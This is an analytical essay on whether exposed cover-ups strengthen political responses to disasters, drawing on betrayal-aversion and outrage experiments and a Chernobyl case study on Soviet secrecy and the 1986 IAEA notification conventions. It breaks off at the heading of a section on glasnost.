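# When an exposed cover-up strengthens the political response to a disaster

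## What an exposed cover-up is and what it is compared with

A cover-up is the deliberate hiding or falsifying of facts about a harm or danger by the people or organisations responsible for it. Governments have hidden accidents and epidemics, and companies have hidden the dangers of their products, sometimes for decades. A cover-up is exposed when some of the hidden facts reach the public, or a government, against the wishes of those who hid them. This can happen when an employee leaks them, a court orders the files opened, or an outsider takes a measurement that does not match the official account.

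Cover-ups seem to have contradictory political effects. Hiding a disaster should weaken the political response, because voters and legislators cannot react to something they haven't heard about, and that is usually why people hide it. Yet new international agreements followed Chernobyl, the 2003 SARS epidemic and the release of the tobacco industry's internal documents, and Europe adopted a new vehicle testing law after the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Somebody had first hidden the danger in each case, but the hiding may not have strengthened the response. The same harm, reported honestly at the start, might have led to the same treaty or law, and sooner.

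### Cover-ups, delays and mistakes

In *Concerted Collusion*, Montgomery (2022) defines a cover-up as an attempt to stop the public discovering a serious crime or mistake. He says researchers have studied cover-ups less systematically than corruption in general. His example is Hillsborough, the fatal crush at an English football stadium in 1989. Low-ranking police officers wrote free-form accounts of the day on blank paper. Mid-ranking officers then amended those accounts for the official record without the writers' consent, removing what reflected badly on the police and adding what counted against the victims. Meanwhile, newspapers blamed drunken fans. Montgomery says the cover-up lasted 27 years.

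Hillsborough was a cover-up because police statements were rewritten, not because of the 27-year delay. An organisation may fail to notice a harm for months (slow detection), or notice it but take weeks to tell anyone because its managers are still checking or arguing (slow reporting). It may also publish a wrong figure that it believes. Any of these can do as much damage as a lie and make the public just as angry, but none is a cover-up unless somebody who knew the facts chose to hide or falsify them. Slow reporting can become concealment, and outsiders can seldom tell when that happened without internal records of who knew what.

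*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the first weeks of COVID-19 in the United States, public health officials knew about the virus at least a week before the general public. A gap of that size is ordinary delay. The study also cites press reports that President Trump knew fairly early how serious the outbreak was and played it down, which is much nearer to concealment.

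### Three situations to compare

The party responsible for a harm may voluntarily report it soon after learning of it (prompt disclosure), hide it and later have it exposed, or hide it successfully. A cover-up strengthened the political response if the response after exposure was stronger than the one that prompt disclosure of the same harm would have provoked. Researchers can't observe this baseline, the counterfactual response, so they have to estimate it from similar disasters that were promptly disclosed, from experiments, or from what reformers were already close to passing before the exposure.

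The phrase "the same harm" also needs care, because concealment often increases the harm. People who don't know that a well is contaminated keep drinking from it. When the cover-up is exposed, part of the anger is then about the additional victims, whom an honest warning would have spared, and only part is about the lie.

Exposed cover-ups could regularly produce more reform than prompt disclosure even if hiding harms reduced reform on average. Let *D* be the strength of the response to prompt disclosure, *E* the strength of the response to an exposed cover-up, and *p* the share of cover-ups that are exposed. Suppose that a harm that stays hidden provokes no response, which is a simplification because people it has made ill may demand help without knowing the cause. Then an exposed cover-up produces a stronger response than disclosure if *E* > *D*, but hiding harms strengthens the response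 on average only if *pE* > *D*. If exposure made the response 50% stronger (*E* = 1.5*D*), two-thirds of cover-ups would have to be exposed for the average response to match the response to disclosure.

Nobody knows *p*, because a successful cover-up leaves no press coverage, inquiry or court file to study. Similarly, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) note in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* that we observe only some of the possible political scandals, since the media never take up many of them. By their definition, a scandal needs a transgression, its public revelation, and intensive coverage driven by disapproval, so a leaked memo that no newspaper follows up is an exposure without a scandal. They cite the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who found that scandals break out more readily when a president or governor is already unpopular, because opponents then risk less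 by publicising the matter. A crowded news agenda also makes a scandal less likely.

This filtering biases the evidence. Historians tend to write about cover-ups where the harm was large, the documents were damning or the timing was lucky, and harms like that tend to draw a strong response however they become known. A list of famous exposures followed by famous reforms will therefore probably make exposure look more powerful than it is.

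### Four kinds of response

"Political response" covers at least four things: public attention, punishment of those responsible, new domestic rules, and new international agreements. Some of these often occur without the others, so a single verdict on whether a cover-up "strengthened the response" would hide most of the interesting differences.

Boin, McConnell and 't Hart (2008), in *Governing after crisis*, give the clearest distinction between punishment and rule-making. Accountability, in their terms, concerns past conduct. Officeholders explain what they did, and a parliament, court or the press judges them and may impose sanctions. Learning concerns the future redesign of policies and institutions. Leaders may come out of a crisis stronger, damaged or untouched; the entire Dutch government resigned in 2002 after a report found that it could have done more to prevent the massacre at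 Srebrenica. Policies may be fine-tuned, as at NASA after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, or undergo real reform, as in Belgian criminal justice after the failure to catch the child killer Marc Dutroux. Very occasionally, a crisis ends a whole approach to government. Similar failures can also lead to different regulatory responses. Inquiries blamed poor regulation for both the contaminated water at Walkerton, Ontario, in 2000 and the collapse of a Jerusalem banquet hall in 2001, but only Ontario carried out major regulatory reform.

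After the Hillsborough disaster, an official inquiry could draw lessons at once, while the families' search for justice took 27 years. This was because the police had obscured who was to blame, but not the event itself, which happened in front of a crowd. Boin and his co-authors count Lord Justice Taylor's report on the disaster among the inquiries that established credible facts and made sensible recommendations, and Montgomery accepts that the objective facts were known early on.

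Attention is the easiest of the four to get, but it does not guarantee any of the others. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings get a great deal of political attention in the United States but do not often change policy. They also count eleven laws that Congress passed on COVID-19 between March and the third quarter of 2020, nearly all of which paid for relief, testing and care and did little to prevent another pandemic.

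International agreements are even harder to reach, because they need the consent of governments whose own citizens may not have been harmed. Those governments may be indifferent to an exposure that ruins a company in its home country. But if a government has hidden a danger that crosses borders, its neighbours have their own grievance.

### Focusing events, and who learns first

Most research on how disasters change policy starts from the idea of a focusing event, which is a sudden, striking event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises his account, in which three independent streams run through politics at once. The first is the problems that compete for officials' attention, the second is the solutions that people in and around government have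 worked out, and the third is the politics of the moment, including party strength, interest groups and the national mood. When the streams join, a window opens for advocates to push their solution through.

Problems often go unnoticed in statistics and programme reviews until something draws attention to them. Kingdon wrote that this could be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Some events, he wrote, "simply bowl over everything standing in the way of prominence on the agenda."

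Thomas Birkland found this too loose to study systematically, and in 1997 he narrowed it. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm must fall, or be able to fall, on a particular area or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event "virtually simultaneously." He wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. His definition became the standard one.

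The condition about simultaneous discovery makes sense because officials who hear of an explosion when everyone else does have no time to prepare a version of it or settle the matter quietly among themselves. But a concealed disaster doesn't meet this condition, since the people responsible know first and the cover-up is meant to keep the public from knowing at all.

DeLeo and his co-authors, including Birkland himself, found that COVID-19 fitted the definition badly. The pandemic was rare but not sudden, it was global, and policymakers knew about it before the public did. It still dominated Congress and the press. The researchers kept the definition but placed events on a continuum, according to how fast the signs of a problem accumulate and how long its effects last.

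Culpepper and colleagues go further and drop the condition about when the facts become known and to whom. In their example, the financial crisis of 2008, Goldman Sachs knew that the market was falling well before the general public did, but the crisis was just as much a focusing event for financial regulation. They argue that this timing matters less than whether an event draws attention to a specific occurrence, widens the circle of people fighting over the issue, and is hard for elites to frame as they please. This lets them treat corporate scandals as focusing events, and in a survey experiment they found that reading about a scandal raised support for regulation.

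They are right that an event can still move politics when elites knew about it early. But the 2008 example does not show that such knowledge makes the event *more* powerful, and a bank that foresees a crash is not hiding a harm the way a company with a falsified test record is. Much of the dispute also disappears if the exposure, rather than the original harm, is counted as the event. When a company hid the harm, ministers and voters usually learn of it together, which meets Birkland's condition. When a government hid it, some policymakers already knew, so the case fits only the looser definition.

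### How exposure could strengthen or weaken a response

Most obviously, an exposed cover-up adds betrayal to a disaster. People tend to react more strongly to harm from something they trusted to protect them than to equal harm from another source, which psychologists call betrayal aversion. A cover-up also gives people someone to blame. Culpepper and colleagues argue that a corporate scandal reduces a complicated policy question to a simple moral story in which a clear wrongdoer breaks a norm, and that the resulting anger crosses party lines more easily than anger at a politician does. Most voters have no settled view on technology or banking rules, so such a story can move them.

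Exposure may also point to a particular remedy. Many safety rules depend on operators reporting their own failures. A hidden accident is evidence that this arrangement does not work, whereas a promptly reported one is, if anything, evidence that it does. Exposing a hidden accident therefore strengthens the case for inspectors, independent measurements or penalties for silence. Hiding something in a large organisation also takes memos, instructions and altered files, which can later be used in court to establish who knew and when. At Hillsborough, the differences between officers' first accounts and their official statements were themselves evidence.

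Proof that officials knew of a danger early may strengthen some kinds of response more than others. Boin and colleagues observe that leaders have little explaining to do when a crisis seems unforeseeable, but are in trouble when people believe that someone could have foreseen it. A record of concealment removes that excuse, which should make punishment more likely. DeLeo and his co-authors, however, list the claim that nobody could have foreseen an event among the things that make focusing events more influential, because it lets the officials who must deal with the problem attribute it to chance. Officials accused of concealment have less reason to open the problem to discussion.

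The delay caused by a cover-up works against all this. Ansell, Boin and Kuipers, in *Institutional crisis and the policy agenda*, describe how a crisis briefly opens a window for issues to get through, and a cover-up can keep that window shut while the injuries are fresh and the public is most alarmed. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which single disasters seldom opened the way to reform, but repeated experience of the same problem did. If an operator hides each incident in a series, the public doesn't learn that the problem keeps recurring. Exposure can reveal the whole series at once, but by then witnesses may have forgotten or died, the managers responsible may have retired, and the company can say that it has since changed its equipment and practices.

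Exposing a liar can also hinder reform. Boin and his co-authors describe how, after a crisis, the parties fight over whether the event is isolated or a symptom of something deeper, and whether a few people or many are to blame. Once someone is proven to have lied, it becomes very attractive to treat the event as isolated and blame a few people. Leaders who want to reassure the public that the system is basically sound can then punish the culprit without changing the rules for other firms or agencies. Arguments over who knew what can also crowd out debate about what to change, especially when one inquiry leads to another. For example, fifteen congressional committees and subcommittees looked into aspects of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Congress still passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year, and the spill had been public from the start.

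## What experiments show about anger at hidden dangers

Historians can't observe the same disaster with and without a cover-up, but experimenters can approximate this by telling two groups of people about the same leak or defect and changing only how those responsible behaved. Researchers in several fields have run such experiments, mostly to measure anger, trust or perceived danger. Culpepper and colleagues did measure support for regulation, but they did not vary whether anyone had hidden anything.

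### Betrayal by a protector

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff started the research on betrayal aversion in 2003 by asking people to choose between two cars that were identical except for their airbags. According to *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015), a driver in a serious accident had a 2% risk of dying with the first airbag. With the second, the risk was 1%, plus a 0.01% risk that the airbag itself would deploy with enough force to kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 drivers would die with the first airbag and 101 with the second, including one killed by the airbag. Choosing the first car to avoid that one death would therefore mean accepting 99 more deaths overall.

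In a later version of the experiment, most participants avoided the safer airbag, according to ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds*. Across five studies in *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff (2011) found several conditions that weaken this effect. People were more willing to take the safer option when they saw positive imagery or a visual display of the risks, or when they were choosing for somebody else. The effect also shrank when the betrayal was an omission rather than an action. If that carries over to cover-ups, a company that keeps quiet about a defect should provoke less anger than one that falsifies its test results, though the airbag studies didn't test this. All these results come from the same two researchers.

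The airbag experiment separates the source of a risk from its size, but it doesn't involve concealment. Participants knew all the numbers and were choosing a product, whereas the public after a cover-up is reacting to harm already done. Another of Koehler and Gershoff's findings is closer to the political question: participants saw treason as a greater betrayal when a military officer committed it than when an orchestra conductor did. People also tend to want harsher punishment for those who harm someone they had a duty to protect, such as a day care worker who abuses a child. By the same reasoning, a safety regulator that hides an accident should make people angrier than a firm with no special duty to the public that does the same. But this is evidence about punishment, and people who want an official jailed don't necessarily want new rules.

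Economists have studied betrayal with money instead. In a simple trust game, one player can keep a sure $10 or trust a stranger, who then either shares the proceeds fairly or takes most of them. To separate dislike of betrayal from dislike of risk, experimenters offer other players a lottery with the same payoffs and ask both groups for the lowest odds they would accept. In the original study, by Bohnet and Zeckhauser in 2004, the gamble paid either $15 or $8. People accepted the lottery at a 37% chance of winning but wanted a 54% chance that the stranger would share fairly (summarised in Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011). *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) reported the same reluctance in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman.

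Later results are more mixed. One follow-up only partly replicated the 2004 finding. Aimone and colleagues had 56 economics students play both versions, and the average gap was only about 4 percentage points. About 45% of the students wanted better odds from a person than from chance, but 32% wanted the reverse. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of this literature, describes a brain-imaging experiment in which players trusted a computer 63% of the time and a human partner 49% of the time, and men accounted for the difference. It also reports contrary evidence from Fetchenhauer and Dunning, who compared a trust game with an equivalent lottery. People probably dislike betrayal on average, but they vary a great deal.

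*What you don't know won't hurt you* used a variant of the game that held the odds of betrayal fixed and changed whether players could find out that their own partner had betrayed them. Players trusted less when they could find out, even though they stood to lose the same money either way. Learning of a betrayal seems to hurt in its own right, and an exposed cover-up adds roughly this hurt to the harm people have already suffered. But in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, partners betrayed more often when the other player would never learn of it, and the expected return from trusting fell.

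### Bad news, good news and prior attitudes

A cover-up may also matter because trust is easier to destroy than to build. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, argued this in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). He asked 103 college students to imagine 45 news items about the management of a large nuclear power plant near their homes, and to rate how strongly each would raise or lower their trust. Some items were reassuring, such as a year without reported safety problems, and others were alarming, such as the discovery that plant officials had covered up a potential safety problem. The alarming items lowered trust much more than the reassuring ones raised it, a pattern called the trust asymmetry.

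The students were predicting their reactions to hypothetical events, and the good and bad items were not equivalent, since a year without reported problems is an absence of news and a discovered cover-up is a specific act by particular people. Slovic also compared bad news with good news, while the comparison that matters for political response is between a cover-up and an honest report of an accident, which is bad news too. His result suggests that a cover-up reduces trust in an operator, but it doesn't show how much of that trust the operator would have lost by admitting the problem.

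Prior attitudes also change the result. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) found that people who already trusted the nuclear industry interpreted new events more favourably, whether good or bad. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again affected trust more than good news, but how much more depended on what people already thought of the technology. An exposed cover-up may therefore mainly confirm the opinion of people who already distrusted the industry, while the industry's supporters find reasons to excuse the cover-up. A cross-party response needs some of those supporters to change their minds.

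### Leaking barrels and public outrage

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, has a different explanation for why people react to a small hazard as though it were a large one. In *Outrage at a company by governments, suppliers, or competitors* (2015), he summarises it as "Risk = Hazard + Outrage." Hazard is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Outrage covers the rest, including whether people trust those in charge and have any control over what happens. He took much of this from earlier work by Slovic and others, but he treats outrage as part of the risk, whereas others had treated it as a distortion of judgement. In his example, a factory's neighbours correctly notice that the manager is dishonest, then assume, sometimes wrongly, that the factory's emissions are dangerous.

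The neighbours have some reason for their inference, since the manager is often their main source of information about the emissions. Researchers have debated a similar question about betrayal aversion. Sunstein (2005), in *Moral heuristics*, argued that moral intuitions are often rules of thumb that can lead people into error. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, replied that the risk of betrayal is different. A strong reaction to a cover-up could likewise be a sensible response to learning that a source is unreliable. The experiments measure how strong the reaction is but can't show whether it is justified.

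*Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) describes three experiments in which Sandman tested his account with New Jersey residents. Of all these studies, the first experiment comes closest to an exposed cover-up. Volunteers in a suburb read an invented newspaper story about barrels of hazardous waste, some of them leaking. Every version gave the same information about the danger. In one, the state environmental agency called a public meeting to explain the problem and answered questions openly. In the other, the agency had found the barrels two years earlier and told nobody, and this came out only when a councilwoman spoke to reporters.

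The secrecy made people much angrier. Of those who read about the secretive agency, 84.8% said they would feel angry if they lived there, compared with 42.5% of those who read about the open one. They also trusted the agency less, but they did not think the barrels were much more dangerous. Their average rating of seriousness was 4.59 on a six-point scale, versus 4.18 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of 86 people.

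Even this experiment does not isolate the effect of concealment. The secretive agency was also rude, releasing facts only after repeated questions and suggesting that residents were silly to worry, so its rudeness may have caused some of the anger. The same volunteers read a second story, about a planned waste incinerator. Unlike the first, it included a policy question, which was whether the state should build the incinerator. Answers barely differed between the versions. This is weak evidence against an effect, because readers hardly noticed the secrecy in this story, rating the two agencies almost equally likely to be withholding information.

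In the second experiment, the researchers made the contrast starker and did not let the 156 participants look back at the story. In one version, an unhelpful spokesman refused to name the chemicals because residents "probably wouldn't understand them anyway," and the story also described angry townspeople. This time the seriousness rating for that version was nearly twice as high, at 4.96, compared with 2.65 for the open version. The two versions also differed in their technical information, though the researchers regarded it as identical. In the open version the spokesman handed out a list of the chemicals, while the other version said that their exact composition was still unknown. A careful reader could reasonably conclude that an unknown chemical was the greater danger.

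In the third experiment, 595 people read about a chemical spill. The researchers varied how the agency and the neighbours behaved and how much technical detail the story gave. In one extra version, the spill was about 100,000 times worse. Unresponsive officials and furious residents raised perceived risk more than the far worse spill did. Sandman emphasizes this striking comparison in *Hazard Versus Outrage*, but even the effect of outrage was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Outrage did not make people significantly more willing to spend $500 on testing their water. Each participant also read only one spill story and had nothing to compare it with, while the victims of a real disaster can see what it has done.

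Secrecy and contempt reliably made people angry, but they had an uneven effect on how much danger people saw and little effect on what people said they would do about it. None of the three experiments asked whether people wanted stricter laws. Sandman, drawing on his consulting work, describes two kinds of culture. In one, people treat misconduct as a betrayal of trust and demand new, more trustworthy managers. In the other, they blame weak oversight and demand more outside control, including government regulation. If he is right, the same exposed cover-up would lead to resignations in one country and new rules in another. However, he offers no data for this, and he adds that both concerns matter everywhere.

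### From anger to support for regulation

Culpepper and colleagues tested whether anger leads to support for regulation, using 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In March 2023 they asked a representative sample in each country about political attitudes and views on technology companies. Ten days later they invited the same people back and randomly gave each person one of two articles. One covered the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used a Facebook app to obtain private information that it could use to target voters, from as many as 87 million users. The other was a neutral article about the business of a well-known retailer, such as Office Depot in the United States or Carrefour in France.

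Participants then said how far they agreed with four statements about regulating technology companies, including one that they would accept more regulation even if it meant fewer inventions like the iPhone. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5. Reading about the scandal raised the score in all four countries, by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. The increases in France and Germany did not differ significantly from either. The researchers had originally expected no effect in the United States because the big technology companies are American. The article had a larger effect on how important people considered the issue, which rose by 0.44 points on average and by 0.55 in France and the United States. It made people significantly more willing to sign petitions, contact politicians or take similar action in Germany and the United States, but not in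 France or Britain.

These shifts are modest on a five-point scale, but they could matter politically because people on the right responded about as much as people on the left. Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, the share strongly supporting regulation rose from 36% to 50%. Among progressives it rose from 53% to 63%. Culpepper and his co-authors interpret this as a majority that crosses party lines. However, the percentages compare readers' answers before and after the article, not their answers with those of people who read about a retailer, so part of the rise may come from answering the questions a second time. Counting only strong supporters can also make a small shift look large if many people start just below that cut-off.

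Anger seems to account for most of the scandal article's effect on support for regulation. The article raised anger by 1.58 points, and each extra point of anger went with 0.144 points more support, so multiplying the two gives an effect through anger of about 0.23 points. The researchers estimate that anger accounted for more than 99% of the total effect. That estimate needs caution because they randomly assigned which article people read, not how angry people became. The article also taught people things they hadn't known, and if new knowledge and anger rose together, some of the effect of the knowledge would be counted as an effect of anger.

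The scandal had a larger effect on people who had been less angry at technology companies before the experiment. They moved by 0.316 points, while those who had been angrier moved by only 0.125. This looks different from the trust studies, in which people interpreted new events according to what they already believed. The angriest people may have moved less partly because they already wanted strict regulation and had little room to move. But the result also suggests that exposing a scandal can persuade people who were not hostile to the industry, at least on a subject where few of them had firm views.

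None of this measures what a cover-up adds. One group read that a company had failed to protect people's data and the other read about office supplies, so the difference between their answers reflects everything that was bad about the Facebook story. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected the answers by itself. Some readers may have been angry about that rather than about the data.

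To measure how concealment affects support for regulation, experimenters would have to describe the same data breach to everyone and vary only how it became known. One group would read that the company reported the breach within days, and another that managers hid it until an employee leaked the emails. A third could read that the company failed to notice it for a year, which would separate anger at lying from anger at delay. Neither Sandman's team nor Culpepper's ran this comparison. Sandman's team varied secrecy but measured anger, and Culpepper's measured support for regulation but didn't vary secrecy. Combining their results could mislead, because anger at a secretive agency may not have the same political effect as anger at Facebook. People who learn that a government agency hid something may not want to give it more power.

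### Owning up, apologising and denying

Some researchers have varied who reveals a damaging fact. Lawyers use the term "stealing thunder" for disclosing the worst fact about their own client before the other side can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested the tactic on mock jurors in two simulated trials. The damaging information did less harm when the client's own side revealed it first, apparently in part because the jurors then found that side more credible. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) applied the idea to organisations in *Stealing thunder*. Readers found an organisation more credible when it disclosed its own crisis first, and those who found it more credible also thought the crisis less severe.

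If an early admission makes a harm seem less serious, prompt disclosure will provoke a weaker response than the harm alone would suggest. The response to an exposed cover-up can then be stronger than the response to prompt disclosure, even if the cover-up itself adds little anger. For example, a company that reports an accident quickly may calm the public enough to avoid a new law. But these experiments compare a confession with a revelation by somebody else, which need not involve a cover-up, and they measure credibility and verdicts rather than political responses. They also leave out cases in which nobody would ever have found out about the harm.

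Experiments on politicians' apologies seem to point the other way. In *Why Politicians Won't Apologize* (2024), Hamrak, Simonovits and colleagues showed more than 10,000 American adults news stories about John Miller, a fictional member of Congress caught up in a sex scandal. In the first experiment, with 7,880 people, the accusation ranged from an extramarital affair to rape, and Miller either admitted it and apologised or denied everything. For every accusation, support for his resignation was lower after a denial than after an apology, by 5.5 points out of 100 for the affair and 18.6 for rape. A second experiment, with 998 people, also measured opinion before he responded. Denial helped him, while an apology did not help over an affair and hurt him when the accusation was assault.

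The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Miller apologises after someone else has accused him, so he has already lost the chance to disclose the damaging fact first. When he denies it instead, voters are left unsure whether he did it, so confessing looks worse by comparison than it did in the mock trials, where jurors learned the damaging fact whichever side revealed it.

The third experiment, with 1,244 people, removed some of that doubt and came close to measuring the penalty for a lie. Everyone read that Miller had sent sexual messages and eventually saw evidence for it. People who read his denial and then the evidence contradicting it supported his resignation only about 1 point more than people who saw the evidence with no response from him. A denial that came after the evidence helped him, cutting support for his resignation by about 4 points. Apologising made no statistically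 significant difference.

Hamrak and colleagues conclude that voters would not punish the dishonesty even when evidence was available. Their study is the most direct evidence against the idea that the cover-up is worse than the crime, because it compares a proven offence with the same offence plus a lie. The result may not apply directly to hidden disasters. Readers who saw only the evidence put the chance that the accusation was true at about 80%, so some may never have regarded the denial as a lie. Readers were asked about one man's job and could not call for new rules. The lie also did voters no physical harm, unlike a cover-up that leaves people exposed to a danger.

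## Chernobyl, 1986: Soviet secrecy, the nuclear conventions and glasnost

The Soviet government hid the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant for less than three days, but it hid other facts about the disaster for years. People often credit the failed cover-up with two international conventions on nuclear accidents and with glasnost, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of allowing more open discussion of public affairs. The conventions followed within months and dealt partly with the secrecy. The cover-up's effect on glasnost is harder to establish, because Gorbachev had announced the policy before the accident.

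### From the explosion to the Vienna meeting

The plant stood near Pripyat, a town of 47,000 people in Soviet Ukraine, about 100 kilometres north of Kiev. At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a badly run safety test, the power of reactor 4 rose out of control and an explosion destroyed it. Moscow received reports within hours, but they were wrong. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, includes the diary of Vitaly Vorotnikov, a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He recorded that the plant's director had reported the fire out and the reactor undamaged. In its first report, the Energy Ministry also said there was no need to evacuate the town.

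Some of the first day's silence came from slow detection, but some was already concealment. The CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987), then a secret research paper, cites testimony from the plant managers' trial that officials ordered staff to keep quiet about radiation and reported lower levels than they had measured. Health officers at the Pripyat hospital monitored the radiation but told residents who asked that there had been no accident. Schools and shops stayed open that Saturday. Buses evacuated residents 36 hours after the explosion, with less than an hour's warning.

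Sweden exposed the cover-up. Radioactive dust had travelled about 900 miles in roughly a day, and experts in Stockholm used it to work out most of what had happened, according to an essay in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, the archive's second volume, edited by Savranskaya (2020). After angry Swedish demands for information, the Soviet news agency TASS issued a brief statement at 9 p.m. on 28 April, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

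Soviet citizens still learned very little. The KGB confiscated radiation monitors from institutes around Kiev, a city of 2.5 million people. May Day parades went ahead there and in the town of Chernobyl, 15 kilometres from the reactor. The buses that had evacuated Pripyat went back to Kiev for the celebrations and did not return to evacuate Chernobyl until 3 and 4 May. Ukraine's health minister gave his first public warning on 5 May, by which time Poland and Finland were already advising their own citizens. Gorbachev said nothing in public until his television address on 14 May, which he also used to extend a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests.

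The CIA heard conflicting accounts of who had ordered the silence. In one, Ukrainian party leader Vladimir Shcherbitsky contacted Gorbachev within an hour of the accident, and Gorbachev told him to say nothing. In the other, Gorbachev wanted to publish the news quickly but most of the Politburo opposed him. The agency's analysts suspected that Gorbachev's supporters might have spread the second story to protect him. In public, officials said they had wanted to prevent panic. Ivan Yemelyanov, one of the reactor's designers, told an Italian newspaper that "we could not cause terror in Kiev."

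Soviet secrecy made the accident look deadlier abroad than it was. The Soviet government said that two people had died, which the whole US intelligence community found "preposterous," according to a US memo in the National Security Archive collection. Two was the correct number for the first day, though more people died later of radiation sickness. A former dissident claimed that 15,000 people had died in Kiev's hospitals. At least some of the foreign attention therefore came from the secrecy, because people abroad didn't believe the official figure even when it was true.

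In late August, Soviet scientists gave a long technical account of the accident at a Vienna meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civilian nuclear power. They blamed operators who had switched off safety systems and let the reactor become unstable. They acknowledged that extra steam in this type of reactor, the RBMK, increased its power. But they played down what Boris Shcherbina, the head of the government's investigation, had told the Politburo on 3 July. He said RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" by design and the country should stop building them. Savranskaya also quotes his figure of 381 emergency shutdowns at RBMK stations during the previous five-year plan.

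Western governments largely accepted the Vienna account. The IAEA's safety advisers did not revise their own report on the accident until 1992, when they put much more blame on the design, including control rods that could briefly raise the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down. The Vienna meeting was therefore part of the cover-up, even though it did more than any other meeting to restore the Soviet Union's reputation for honesty.

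### The conventions on notification and assistance

Governments acted quickly. In early May, Sweden proposed new safety tasks for the IAEA, and the leaders of seven industrialised countries called for it to expand its guidelines on sharing information about accidents. The agency's board decided on 21 May to have two agreements drafted. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries wrote both between 21 July and 15 August, before the Soviet scientists spoke in Vienna. The IAEA's member states adopted the texts on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The agency told the United Nations General Assembly that about 60 states had signed and that the notification convention had come into force on 27 October.

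The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (copy from the Centre for International Law) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety. The country where the accident happens must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures. The duty covers any reactor, civilian or military, as well as fuel plants, waste sites and nuclear transport.

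The treaty does not cover nuclear weapons or weapons tests, though states "may" notify others about them. Nor does it cover an accident whose effects stay inside one country, or an operator that falsifies safety records without any release, as the Japanese utility TEPCO later did. It provides no inspectors and no penalties, and a state can opt out of binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice. It creates duties only towards the IAEA and other states, so a government could comply fully and still let its own citizens march in a May Day parade under the fallout.

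The threshold for notification was another weakness. The treaty does not specify how much radiation would matter for another state, and it leaves the first judgement to the country that had the accident. On the morning of 26 April, a Soviet official who believed the Energy Ministry's report could have concluded that there was no need to notify other countries. The Swiss expert at the drafting meeting wanted a simpler test, requiring a country to warn others whenever it acted to protect its own population from radiation. The Italian expert refused to join the consensus because of the threshold.

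Some negotiators cited the Soviet delay. In the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Italian delegate argued for a stricter duty to report because the late information had caused difficulties for governments responsible for protecting their populations. Most of the other speakers that morning were more tactful. Sweden's delegate asked for an "open and frank attitude" but didn't accuse Moscow of lacking one, and the delegates of Argentina and South Korea congratulated the Soviet Union on the information it had supplied in August. The preamble to the convention refers to the need to provide information "as early as possible" but does not mention Chernobyl.

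The delegates disagreed more about weapons than about secrecy. Iran's delegate said that only the United States and the Soviet Union had opposed wording that would have included weapons, and that the Soviet Union later softened its position. Argentina said it was frustrated, and Switzerland appealed to the nuclear powers to report accidents involving nuclear weapons voluntarily. Exposure had embarrassed the Soviet government, but it did not make the Soviet Union or the United States give up military secrecy.

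Without the cover-up, governments would probably still have agreed on something. The fallout would have reached Sweden whatever Moscow said, and the Swedish delegate expected countermeasures to cost hundreds of millions of kronor. Governments that wanted nuclear power also needed to reassure voters. The Italian expert said his government would find it hard to keep developing nuclear power without public support, and his Indonesian colleague hoped the conventions would restore confidence in it. Even an honest government would have had trouble reassuring the public. A Swedish report in Savranskaya's collection found that Swedes were not always satisfied with the information they received, "in spite of complete openness," partly because the authorities kept updating it.

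The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), also suggests that the accident itself, apart from the lie, influenced the response. It sets out how a country can ask for help with a nuclear accident and lets other countries decide what they can offer. The treaty has little to do with concealment, but governments adopted it at the same session as the first.

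The cover-up probably helps explain why governments agreed to a binding duty to notify, while the fallout explains why they agreed so quickly. The Nordic countries already had their own agreements on notification, but the Swedish expert said that no multilateral treaty had contained such obligations before. Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, became public the same day and led to no comparable treaty. However, it released little radiation and did not contaminate other countries, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened if the Soviet Union had reported Chernobyl promptly.

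The part of the cover-up that succeeded may have weakened the international response. Italy wanted countries to prioritize common safety standards for building and running reactors, and Shcherbina's warning would have been powerful evidence for that. Instead, the delegates thanked the Soviet Union for its frankness, and the country kept its other RBMK reactors running.

### Whether the failed cover-up produced glasnost

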